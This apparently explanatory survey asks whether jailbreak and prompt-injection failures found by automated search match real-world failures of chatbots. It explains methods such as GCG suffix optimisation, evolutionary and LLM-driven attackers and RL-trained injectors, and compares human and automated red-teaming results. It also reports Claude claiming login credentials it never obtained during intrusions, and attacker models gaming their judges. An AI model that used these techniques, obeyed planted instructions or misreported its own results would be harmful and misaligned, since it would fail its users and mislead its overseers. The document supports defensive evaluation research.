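# Do the failures found by automated search match how deployed AI models fail in practice?

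## What is being compared, and what "representative" can mean

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, but the models sometimes comply anyway. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail before others do. People can do this by hand, or a program can propose inputs, score the model's outputs, keep the best attempts and repeat. A bad output that such a program finds is called a search-found failure. It may or may not resemble failures in the wild, which occur in real use by people who weren't asked to test the model.

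Inputs found by automated search can look very different from those that people use in practice. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to assemble a string of characters that reads as noise. When they added it to the end of a request that a chatbot would normally refuse, the chatbot often answered. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that intruders told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Both inputs got answers that the model's training should have blocked, but it isn't obvious that studying the first teaches a developer anything about the second.

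### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from those probabilities. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual training process. The developer first pre-trains the model on huge quantities of raw internet text, including harmful material, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers written by people. Next, people compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. If the examples and the preferences both favour declining a dangerous request, a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such a request.

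A refusal is only likely, though. The dangerous knowledge from pre-training is still there, and Zou and colleagues describe the later stages as an attempt at repair after the fact. The model usually reads the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's text. The right change to the user's text can make an agreeable opening more probable than a refusal. And because the model samples its answers, the same input may bring a refusal on one try and help on the next. The chance that a given input produces a given bad behaviour is called the elicitation probability.

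A deployed model has further layers around it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together, because an answer that uses code names for chemicals can look harmless by itself. The response to a flagged request varies. SC Media reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5's safeguards either block a flagged cybersecurity request or reroute it to a less powerful model. Providers also limit who gets access and monitor use after the fact, and they can ban accounts.

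This affects the comparison because a search against a bare model with downloadable weights has to overcome only the model's training. If the same input is sent to a commercial service, the probe may block it.

### Who is attacking whom

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The noise string and the fake security testers are both jailbreaks, and in both the attacker is the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which work against the intent of the user.

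In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox might open an email containing an instruction to forward the user's other emails to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the victim is its own user, who has done nothing unusual. NIST explains that the attack is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with no reliable way to tell them apart.

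The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that people who write "prompt injection" often mean jailbreaking. NIST also uses the term broadly, to cover both "direct" prompt injection, which comes from the user, and "indirect" prompt injection, which comes from a third party. Limiting the term to third-party attacks keeps the two threats separate, which is useful because a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

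Other failures involve no attacker, as when a nurse asks about a dose and the model invents a figure. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists hallucination (fluent, false output), harmful bias and users' over-reliance on the system among the risks that are hard to elicit with standard test sets. Such failures can also occur during an attack. Anthropic found that during the 2025 intrusions, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login credentials that did not work. A search that scores inputs by whether they overcome a refusal will not find the invented dose, because the model never refused the nurse's question.

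### Measuring an attack

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. One example is a fraudster with an ordinary chat account, no programming skill and one free evening, who wants a convincing fake bank page. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With the most access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. With less, the attacker sees the probabilities behind each answer. With the least, the attacker sees only the text, as a member of the public does. They also grant every attacker a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. This assumption is common in security research, but it makes the attacker a worst case by design, who may or may not resemble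 anyone using the product.

The attack success rate is the share of tested harmful goals for which an attack is judged to have worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. Suppose a tester tries 100 harmful requests 50 times each and gets exactly one harmful answer for each of 30 requests and none for the rest. The attack success rate is 30%, although only 30 of the 5,000 attempts, or 0.6%, worked.

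The measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. One published method drew 392 answers per request. With *K* at 392 and *p* at 1%, the chance is 98%. The same model given the same input can therefore be reported as failing 1% of the time, which is the rate for someone who asks once, or 98% of the time, which is the rate for a program that samples 392 answers.

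Somebody or something also has to decide which answers count. That is the judge: a person, a language model with a grading instruction, or a crude rule such as "count it as a success unless the reply contains an apology". Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes need not cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their worked example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One model scores 60% and the other 46%, only because the judge over-flags the first and under-flags the second. They suspect a similar distortion between kinds of attack. Noise strings may confuse a model into rambling replies that a judge mistakes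 for compliance, which would flatter exactly the attacks that look least like anything a user would type.

A static attack comes from a fixed list and stays the same whatever the defence, as when a tester replays a file of last year's jailbreaks. An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular defence, as when an attacker notices that a filter reacts to a certain word and rewords the prompt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes static attacks, which are templates written without seeing the defence, from adaptive ones, which use its responses to revise the next attempt. Both kinds can be automated or carried out by hand. A program can replay a fixed list, and real users both reuse fixed prompts and adapt by rephrasing after a refusal.

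### Five questions in one word

Whether search-found failures are representative of real ones depends on what "representative" means. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) calls the word "foundational yet ambiguous" and likens it to what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists senses that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller identified in 1979, including a sample drawn without selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical case, and a sample that covers the population's variety.

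Search-found failures can't be representative in the first of those senses, because a search is designed to keep extreme cases and discard the rest. They can still be informative. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) argues that representativeness is specific to a dimension, so a sample can match the population on one dimension and not on another, and a non-random sample can still match on the dimensions that matter. For search-found failures, five dimensions are worth distinguishing.

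1. **Form.** Do the inputs look alike? This matters most for defences that work on the surface of the text. A filter tuned to catch improbable strings of characters may stop the noise suffix, and will have nothing to say about a polite lie in good English.

2. **Underlying weakness.** Do inputs that look different succeed for the same reason? NIST describes two broad causes behind hand-written jailbreaks. In one, the model's training to follow instructions pulls against its training to refuse. In the other, the input falls outside what safety training covered but within what the model can understand, as with a cipher or a less common language. If a search finds a failure in Morse code and users find one in a language with few speakers, the form differs and the cause may well be shared, in which case one repair could stop both.

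3. **Kind of harm.** Does the failure lead to the same sort of damage? The words alone often can't settle this. In a July 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic observes that what separates legitimate from harmful security work is who is doing it and under what authorization. The post also grades a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools an attacker already has. Its illustration is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a great deal. The same output today gives them nothing, because every scanner detects it.

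4. **Frequency.** Do the failures that a search reaches easily also happen often? A program directs its attempts wherever the score is rising, while most users are writing emails or fixing code. The scale in the Anthropic post has a separate axis for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, and one that takes months of specialist work scores zero there, whatever it unlocks.

5. **Ranking.** Does the model or defence that holds up better under search also hold up better in use? A company choosing between two products can live with a wrong failure rate so long as the order is right.

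A search can rank models correctly even if it badly misestimates how often they fail in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search breaks model A on 60 of 100 harmful goals and model B on 20, while in a million real conversations A gives harmful help 30 times and B 10 times. The search's failure rates are 20,000 times the real ones, so they are useless as estimates of frequency, but they rank the models correctly. Now suppose that B readily believes people who claim professional credentials, a tactic outside the range of inputs the search explored, and that B gives harmful help 90 times in the million. The search scores would stay the same, and a buyer who trusted them would pick B, the worse model.

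### What each kind of evidence can show

A search result on its own shows that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as this kind of "existence proof", without a failure rate. Schwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish red teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which determines their extent by observing people's regular use.

Controlled contests in which programs and people attack the same targets can show whether both find the same failures when they have equal access and the same goals. They are less informative about attackers who choose their own goals. Jailbreaks that users post for one another show which forms people bother to write and share. Chat logs also include ordinary conversations, so they give some idea of how common jailbreaks are, at least on the services whose logs researchers can read.

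Incident reports can show that a particular failure helped a real attacker and what damage followed. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because investigators choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that the company has identified. A measured failure rate in real traffic, or a forecast of one, is a better source for frequency. One way to forecast the rate is deployment simulation, in which a developer replays the openings of real conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves.

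Testing a model before and after a patch can show the patch's coverage, which is the share of real-world risk it removes, but only if the tests include failures from real use. Without those, a patch that overfits, stopping the failures it was built on but few of those that users encounter, will look like a success.

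## How gradient, evolutionary and LLM-driven searches work, and what each tends to find

Nearly every automated attack on a language model runs the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The program proposes candidate inputs, scores them (usually by running them on the target model), selects the best, and updates whatever produces the candidates to improve the next batch. The loop ends when a candidate passes a test of success or the budget runs out.

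Search methods differ in how they generate candidate inputs and in the score they try to raise. The choice of score strongly affects what a search finds, because the search keeps whatever raises it. If the score doesn't measure whether a person would ever type the input, the results will look human-written only if the candidates did from the start.

### Gradient search

The noise string described earlier came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and looks for a suffix of 20 tokens to put after it. The search needs a measure of how close a suffix is to working. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor measure, since a request has many possible answers and the researchers wanted a suffix that worked for many requests. They used a fixed opening instead: a phrase that agrees to help and repeats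 the request. Their assumption was that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −log *p*(compliant opening | request + suffix)

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. The opening has to repeat the request. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

Each round of the search then goes as follows.

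1. For each of the 20 positions, compute the gradient of the loss. It gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if a different token stood there. Keep the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
2. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from that pool.
3. Run the model on all 512 and compute the exact loss for each, since the gradient was only an estimate.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

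Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, or 256,000 runs of the model, for a 20-token string. To get a suffix that works for many requests, they summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each new one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix made this way against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, also worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

GCG produces gibberish because its loss doesn't reward readable English and almost every sequence of 20 tokens is gibberish. Such strings are easy to catch. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *AutoDAN* that a simple filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, can stop GCG's attacks completely.

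GCG also overfits to the models it runs on. In one run on four open models, the suffix's success against other companies' models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss was still falling slowly. Transfer also depends heavily on the target model. By trying several suffixes in turn, Zou and colleagues got answers to 87% of requests from GPT-3.5 and 47% from GPT-4, but only 2% from Claude 2. They suspect that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes GCG suffixes in its abstract as inherently transferable, even when the search used one model and one request. That is hard to reconcile with *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), in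 which GCG suffixes found using Vicuna worked on 57% of goals for GPT-3.5, 4% for GPT-4 and none for Claude 2.

The test of success was also crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". A complete set of harmful instructions would therefore count as a failed attack if it included the word "illegal". Chao and colleagues compared this rule with the majority judgment of three human annotators on 100 replies, and found that it misclassified 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 16% of the real jailbreaks.

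Later gradient methods fix flaws in the objective. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways GCG can achieve its objective without eliciting harmful output. After the compliant opening, the model may refuse in the next sentence or write something safe, such as a function with a dangerous name but harmless code. In the first stage of TAO-Attack's two-stage loss, before the opening appears, the loss penalises refusals that the model tends to give after it. Once the opening appears, the loss penalises the model's current continuation, which pushes the search towards others. The method succeeded on every goal against three models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2, on which plain GCG succeeded on 54%. However, all three models date from 2023, and Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work on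 the text directly.

### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one for fitness, and creates the next generation from the fittest by combining pairs (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). It needs no gradient and can start from text that already works.

Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN starts from a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. A language model rewrites this prompt in many ways to make the first population. Fitness is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the best prompts unchanged and selects parents for the rest, favouring fitter prompts. Pairs of parents swap sentences, and a language model rewrites some of the offspring. A separate step scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then uses high-scoring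 words to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.

The resulting prompts read as normal prose and get past perplexity filters. They also resemble jailbreaks that users write, because Liu and colleagues began with one and considered it "imperative not to deviate too far from it". The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that search and users arrive at the same failures.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it mutated inputs until something breaks. It starts from 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a slot for a harmful question. In each round, the program picks a template and has ChatGPT change it in one of five ways: write a new one in the same style, merge two, add text at the front, shorten it, or rephrase it. The program then inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. A small judge model, trained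 on replies the researchers labelled by hand, classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. Templates that succeed are added to the pool.

A program that always picks the template with the best record tends to keep producing variants of one early success, so Yu and colleagues made GPTFuzzer reduce the reward for long lines of descent. They also kept only templates that work for any question in a single message, dropping those written around one particular request and compressing multi-turn ones into a single turn. The search therefore excludes attacks in which someone builds up to a request over a long conversation or invents a story to fit it.

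Evolutionary methods have since moved beyond fixed templates. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic search with mutations written by a language model to attack defences against prompt injection. One such defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on task. The search got around it with text that presented the malicious action as a required step in the user's own task. Repeating the task doesn't help against this trick, which a human attacker might well think of too.

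*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) evolves whole conversations in which invented earlier turns make the harmful request look like the natural next step. A judge grades each reply from 0 to 5, so a partly harmful answer can still guide the search. To preserve variety, the search splits a tenth of the selection probability equally among all groups of earlier attempts, whatever their scores. Against the open model gpt-oss:120B, the method got a nearly complete harmful answer for 90% of 50 goals. The researchers then sent 40 of the strongest attacks unchanged to commercial models. GPT-5 gave nearly complete harmful answers to 70% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 to 17.5%.

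These conversations have several turns, but the program writes every turn in advance and sends them all to the target in one call, whereas a person in a chat window has to work with the model's actual replies.

### Language models that write the attacks

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method of Chao and colleagues, hands the proposing to a language model. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge marks the answer as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't one, the attacker reads the prompt, the answer and the mark, comments on what to improve, and tries again. The problem that PAIR solves is

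find *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is the target's answer to *P*

In the published set-up, 30 of these exchanges run in parallel with three tries each, so an attack takes at most 90 queries. The prompts are fluent, and their tactics come largely from the attacker's instructions, which Chao and colleagues wrote in three versions based on logical argument, appeal to authority and role-play. The attacker is given the whole exchange so far, but the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones, so PAIR finds prompts that work as a single message.

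Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), expands PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. At each step, the attacker writes several variations. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and after the target answers, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and 38 queries for PAIR. Branching accounts for most of the gain. Without it, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Removing the pruning reduced success much less but nearly doubled the number of queries.

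PAIR's formula counts any prompt as a solution if the judge accepts the answer, even when the judge has misclassified it. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge because it wrongly labelled only 7% of harmless answers as jailbreaks in their test, although it also missed 47% of real jailbreaks. Its mistakes clearly aren't independent, since PAIR recorded no successes against Claude 2 on 100 goals. If they were, 90 harmless answers would produce at least one false success with probability 1 − 0.93^90, or more than 99%. The judge seems to rarely misclassify plain refusals. False successes are more likely to come from answers that adopt the requested tone or role without containing anything useful, and a search that has learned to produce those will appear more successful than it is.

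PAIR and TAP don't change the attacker model, so it forgets what it learned as soon as the attack ends. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that successful tactics become habits. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft give a recent version in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal, a judge gives each a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and the program computes

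advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from that group. The target model receives the earlier turns, unlike PAIR's target, and the attacker learns to respond to its real replies.

Training an attacker against a judge also teaches it to game the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a common failure in which the attacker writes out the harmful answer itself instead of a prompt, and they had to add a rule that gives no reward for this. They also found that the attacks tend to lose their variety during training, and that two published remedies didn't solve this. Such an attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating one tactic.

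OpenAI scaled this approach up in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training a model mainly to write prompt injections with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. In each round, the training program picks a task, such as a web search, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as one search result. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defending model, then submits a final attack. It earns a reward if the attack works, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that change anything a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red also faces many different defenders, so that it learns to probe for weaknesses instead of memorising those of one model. In one attack, the planted search result imitated the defender's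 reasoning, and the defender acted on it as if the reasoning were its own.

### Goals and instructions come from people

Each of these programs has to be given a definition of harm. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a list of 500 harmful instructions, along with GCG. Three years later, Bullwinkel and colleagues still train their attackers on goals from AdvBench, and Xu and colleagues test on it. A search using such a list can show whether a model will help with the listed instructions, but not whether the model fails in ways the list omits.

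The wording of red-teaming instructions also matters, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Psychologists use "framing effect" to mean that people decide differently when the same problem is worded differently. The researchers first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then ran an experiment in which they varied only the instructions and kept the attacker, the search method (PAIR) and the judge the same.

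They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making one named poison. This gave 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts for each and used them on five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all, of which 20,812 produced usable results. The attack success rates, pooled over the five models, were:

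| Harm named in the instructions | In general | Narrower type | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| To autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Some models were much more sensitive to the instruction's level of detail than these averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, success at eliciting physical harm was 13.9% with the general instruction and about 5% with either of the more detailed ones. A team that used the instruction about the poison would judge the model far safer than a team that used the general one. Part of the gap may arise because the general instruction allows milder harms, which the success rate counts the same as severe ones.

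The success rate also varied with other features of the instructions. It was 21.7% when they included examples and 14.4% without them. It was 15.1% when they defined the harm and 18.7% otherwise. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones. These differences are harder to interpret because Feffer and colleagues didn't assign the features at random. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so something else about those texts could be responsible.

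Overall, a typical change in the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a change of target model. The patterns held when a frontier model replaced the attacker or the target. Their effect on any single attack is modest, since the measured features of the instructions explain about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Still, when a search finds few harms of some kind, the result partly reflects what people asked it to look for.

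### Who could run these searches

Most of the methods need something that a person with an ordinary chat account doesn't have.

| Method | What it needs from the target | Could an ordinary user run it? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, Zou and colleagues | Weights and gradients | Only on a downloaded model, though anyone can paste in a finished suffix |
| AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues | The probability of a chosen opening | Not from a chat window |
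| GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues | Text replies, often hundreds | With programming skill and an account that survives the attempts |
| PAIR and TAP, Chao and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues | Text replies, usually under 100 | Yes, with some programming, and a patient person could imitate it by hand |
| ContextualJailbreak, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Text replies to conversations written in advance | Through a developer interface, but not in a chat window |
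| GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues | Repeated trials, the user's latest message and often token probabilities | No |

GPT-Red also has more access than the attacker it is meant to represent would usually have. Someone who hides instructions in a web page usually can't see what the user has just asked, and can rarely test the attack on the user's own assistant first.

Automated search and real use also differ in how many requests can be made. A laboratory can send a model hundreds of dangerous requests in an afternoon, while a customer who does so may lose their account.

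### Maximising and sampling

Even a search with realistic access answers a different question from the one that matters in deployment. Let *f*(*x*) be the elicitation probability of input *x*. A search tries to find

*x*\* = the input with the highest *f*(*x*), among those the search can reach

and it uses a score, such as GCG's loss or a judge's mark, in place of *f* itself. In deployment, inputs arrive from people. If *D*(*x*) is the share of traffic that consists of input *x*, the failure rate is

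rate = Σ *D*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

summed over all inputs. *D* appears nowhere in the search problem, so the answer to that problem need not say anything about the rate. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 90% of the time to one noise string and never otherwise. Model B does so 90% of the time for one in every thousand ordinary requests. A perfect search reports 90% for both. If nobody ever types the string, A's failure rate in use is zero, while B's is 0.09%.

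A search doesn't give even an upper limit on the rate. The rate is an average, so it can't exceed the true maximum of *f*, but a search finds only the highest value among the inputs it tried. If it tried only single messages in English and never got above 1%, the model could still fail 5% of the time in long conversations or in other languages. A forecast of the rate has to start from samples of *D*, even if it then extrapolates from the worst of them.

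In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how optimising an attacker for success moves its prompts away from what users write. They trained a small language model on real user prompts, then calculated a fidelity score by dividing its perplexity on real prompts by its perplexity on the attacker's prompts. A score of 1 means the attacker's wording is as predictable as that of real users. Before tuning, the attacker succeeded with 21.1% of its prompts and had a fidelity of 0.475. After training on its own successes, it succeeded with 56.2%, but fidelity fell to 0.433 and its prompts covered fewer topics. When the researchers also rewarded natural wording and removed near-duplicates, success was 48.4%, fidelity rose to 0.506, and the number of topics rose by more than three quarters.

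A search can produce more natural prompts if its objective rewards natural wording, but those prompts tend to succeed less often. Such an objective makes only the wording more realistic, so a prompt can sound like a user's and still ask for something no user has ever wanted.

A developer can learn something about real use from the maximum in two situations. The first is when the input found shares a weakness with other inputs. Let *W* be the set of all inputs that succeed for the same reason. Together they contribute *D*(*W*) times their average *f* to the failure rate. The input a search finds may never occur in real traffic, but it is still informative if other members of *W* do. The injection disguised as a required step is a likely example. Its exact text fits one test scenario, but anyone who can plant text where an assistant will read it could exploit the same confusion. The search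 doesn't measure *D*(*W*), so estimating it requires evidence from real traffic.

The other situation arises when real attackers optimise too. Traffic is then a mixture:

*D* = (1 − *ε*) · *D*_ordinary + *ε* · *D*_attack

where *ε* is the attackers' share. People who rephrase after each refusal and keep what works are running the four-step loop by hand, and their inputs drift towards high values of *f* just as a program's do. With invented numbers, if one request in 100,000 comes from such a person and half of those succeed, that makes five harmful answers per million requests, possibly more than everyone else causes by accident. Attackers can also copy. Once somebody posts an input that works, its share of traffic is no longer zero, however strange it looks.

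A search models these attackers well to the extent that it matches their goals, access and budget. One determined person could run PAIR, which uses 90 queries and the model's text replies. GCG's 256,000 runs are realistic only for someone who has a model's weights, and using the result against a commercial service also depends on the suffix working on that service's model.

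## Controlled tests of automated search against human attackers

Experiments in which people and programs attack the same model come closest to a fair comparison of the two, but the results conflict. People did far better in 2024 and still had an edge in 2025 against much stronger searches, while automated attacks did better in records from a hacking platform. Much of the conflict comes from how much effort went into each side's attacks and how the researchers counted successes.

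### The Scale AI experiment of 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers from the company Scale AI attacked four defended models through a chat interface. They tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours listed in HarmBench, a standard test set. Each model was a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with a different defence. RR (also called Circuit Breakers) and CYGNET alter the model's internal activations so that it breaks off when an answer turns harmful. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

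A tester had at most 30 minutes for each behaviour. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted only if both a human reviewer and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answer harmful. The automated attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and two older methods, all run with HarmBench's default settings.

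| Share of behaviours broken | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| At least one automated attack | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0%, from CYGNET's developers |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0%, from CYGNET's developers |

On the three defences that Li and colleagues tested against both human and automated attacks, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. A successful human attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

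The human attackers used more than one turn of conversation in 91.62% of their successful HarmBench attacks. Nobody asked them to use a single message, so they may not have needed the extra turns. But one of their tactics was to ask a series of questions that each look harmless and together amount to the forbidden request. The six programs send only one message, so none of them could have found such an attack.

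CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, yet people broke it more often. If that is right, a buyer who relied on automated tests would choose the wrong defence. The evidence is thin, though, because CYGNET's automated scores come from its developers' own paper, and the developers may have used a different system prompt. The other three defences rank in the same order under both kinds of attack, with RR strongest, then LAT, then DERTA, but the gaps between them differ. RR and LAT are 1.7 points apart under automated attack and 23.7 points apart under human attack.

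Li and colleagues warn that their results are not "a declaration that human red teaming is superior". People could hold a conversation with the model and choose among three temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are, while GCG had access to the model's weights, which people never saw. Budgets were measured in minutes for people and optimisation steps for programs, and human testing cost orders of magnitude more. The scoring probably didn't favour people, since GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved.

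### Twelve defences against tuned attacks

By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used four types of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, genetic search with a language model, and human red teaming. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it, rather than running every attack on every defence. They checked the successes by hand.

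| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted text | Genetic search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
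| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | Genetic search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a detector | Genetic search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | Genetic search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Genetic search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

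Some of these figures depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the genetic search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. A fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a test of assistants that encounter planted instructions, succeeded in 0% of cases in each of the same set-ups. A developer who tested only with the template would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence.

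Circuit Breakers is the method that Li and colleagues call RR, so its result bears directly on the Scale AI experiment. Six attacks with default settings had together broken 8.3% of behaviours. The attack that reached 100% used a language model that proposed a string, read the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 of these sessions for each goal, and training then adjusted the attacker's weights. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker the methods section of the Circuit Breakers paper. The score drew on the target's output probabilities, so the attacker had more access than Scale AI's testers, who saw only text.

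The human attackers were more than 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They planted instructions in material that an AI assistant would read, and together they beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios, the competitors and the genetic search attacked the same defence and model. People succeeded in all 29 and the search in 20 (69%). The search had up to 800 queries per scenario, whereas the best participant needed as few as 50.

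That comparison sets the combined results of many people against a single run of a program. In a hypothetical example, if 200 people each had a 2% chance of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, even though almost everyone would fail. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that the search would do better with several independent runs. They also compared the search with individuals, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

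### Human creativity or weak automation

Human attackers may do better than automated search because they are inventive, or because the programs they are compared with are weak and badly tuned. The results for Circuit Breakers support the second explanation, since the defence withstood most attacks run with default settings but none of the tuned ones. The low automated score in 2024 was therefore largely due to the attacks that Li and colleagues had available.

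Human creativity may explain why only people solved nine of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attempts, only techniques already known from the literature or the internet. If searches mostly recombine known techniques, people still have to invent them. But the nine scenarios could also result from pooling the attempts of hundreds of people, and the competition doesn't separate these two explanations.

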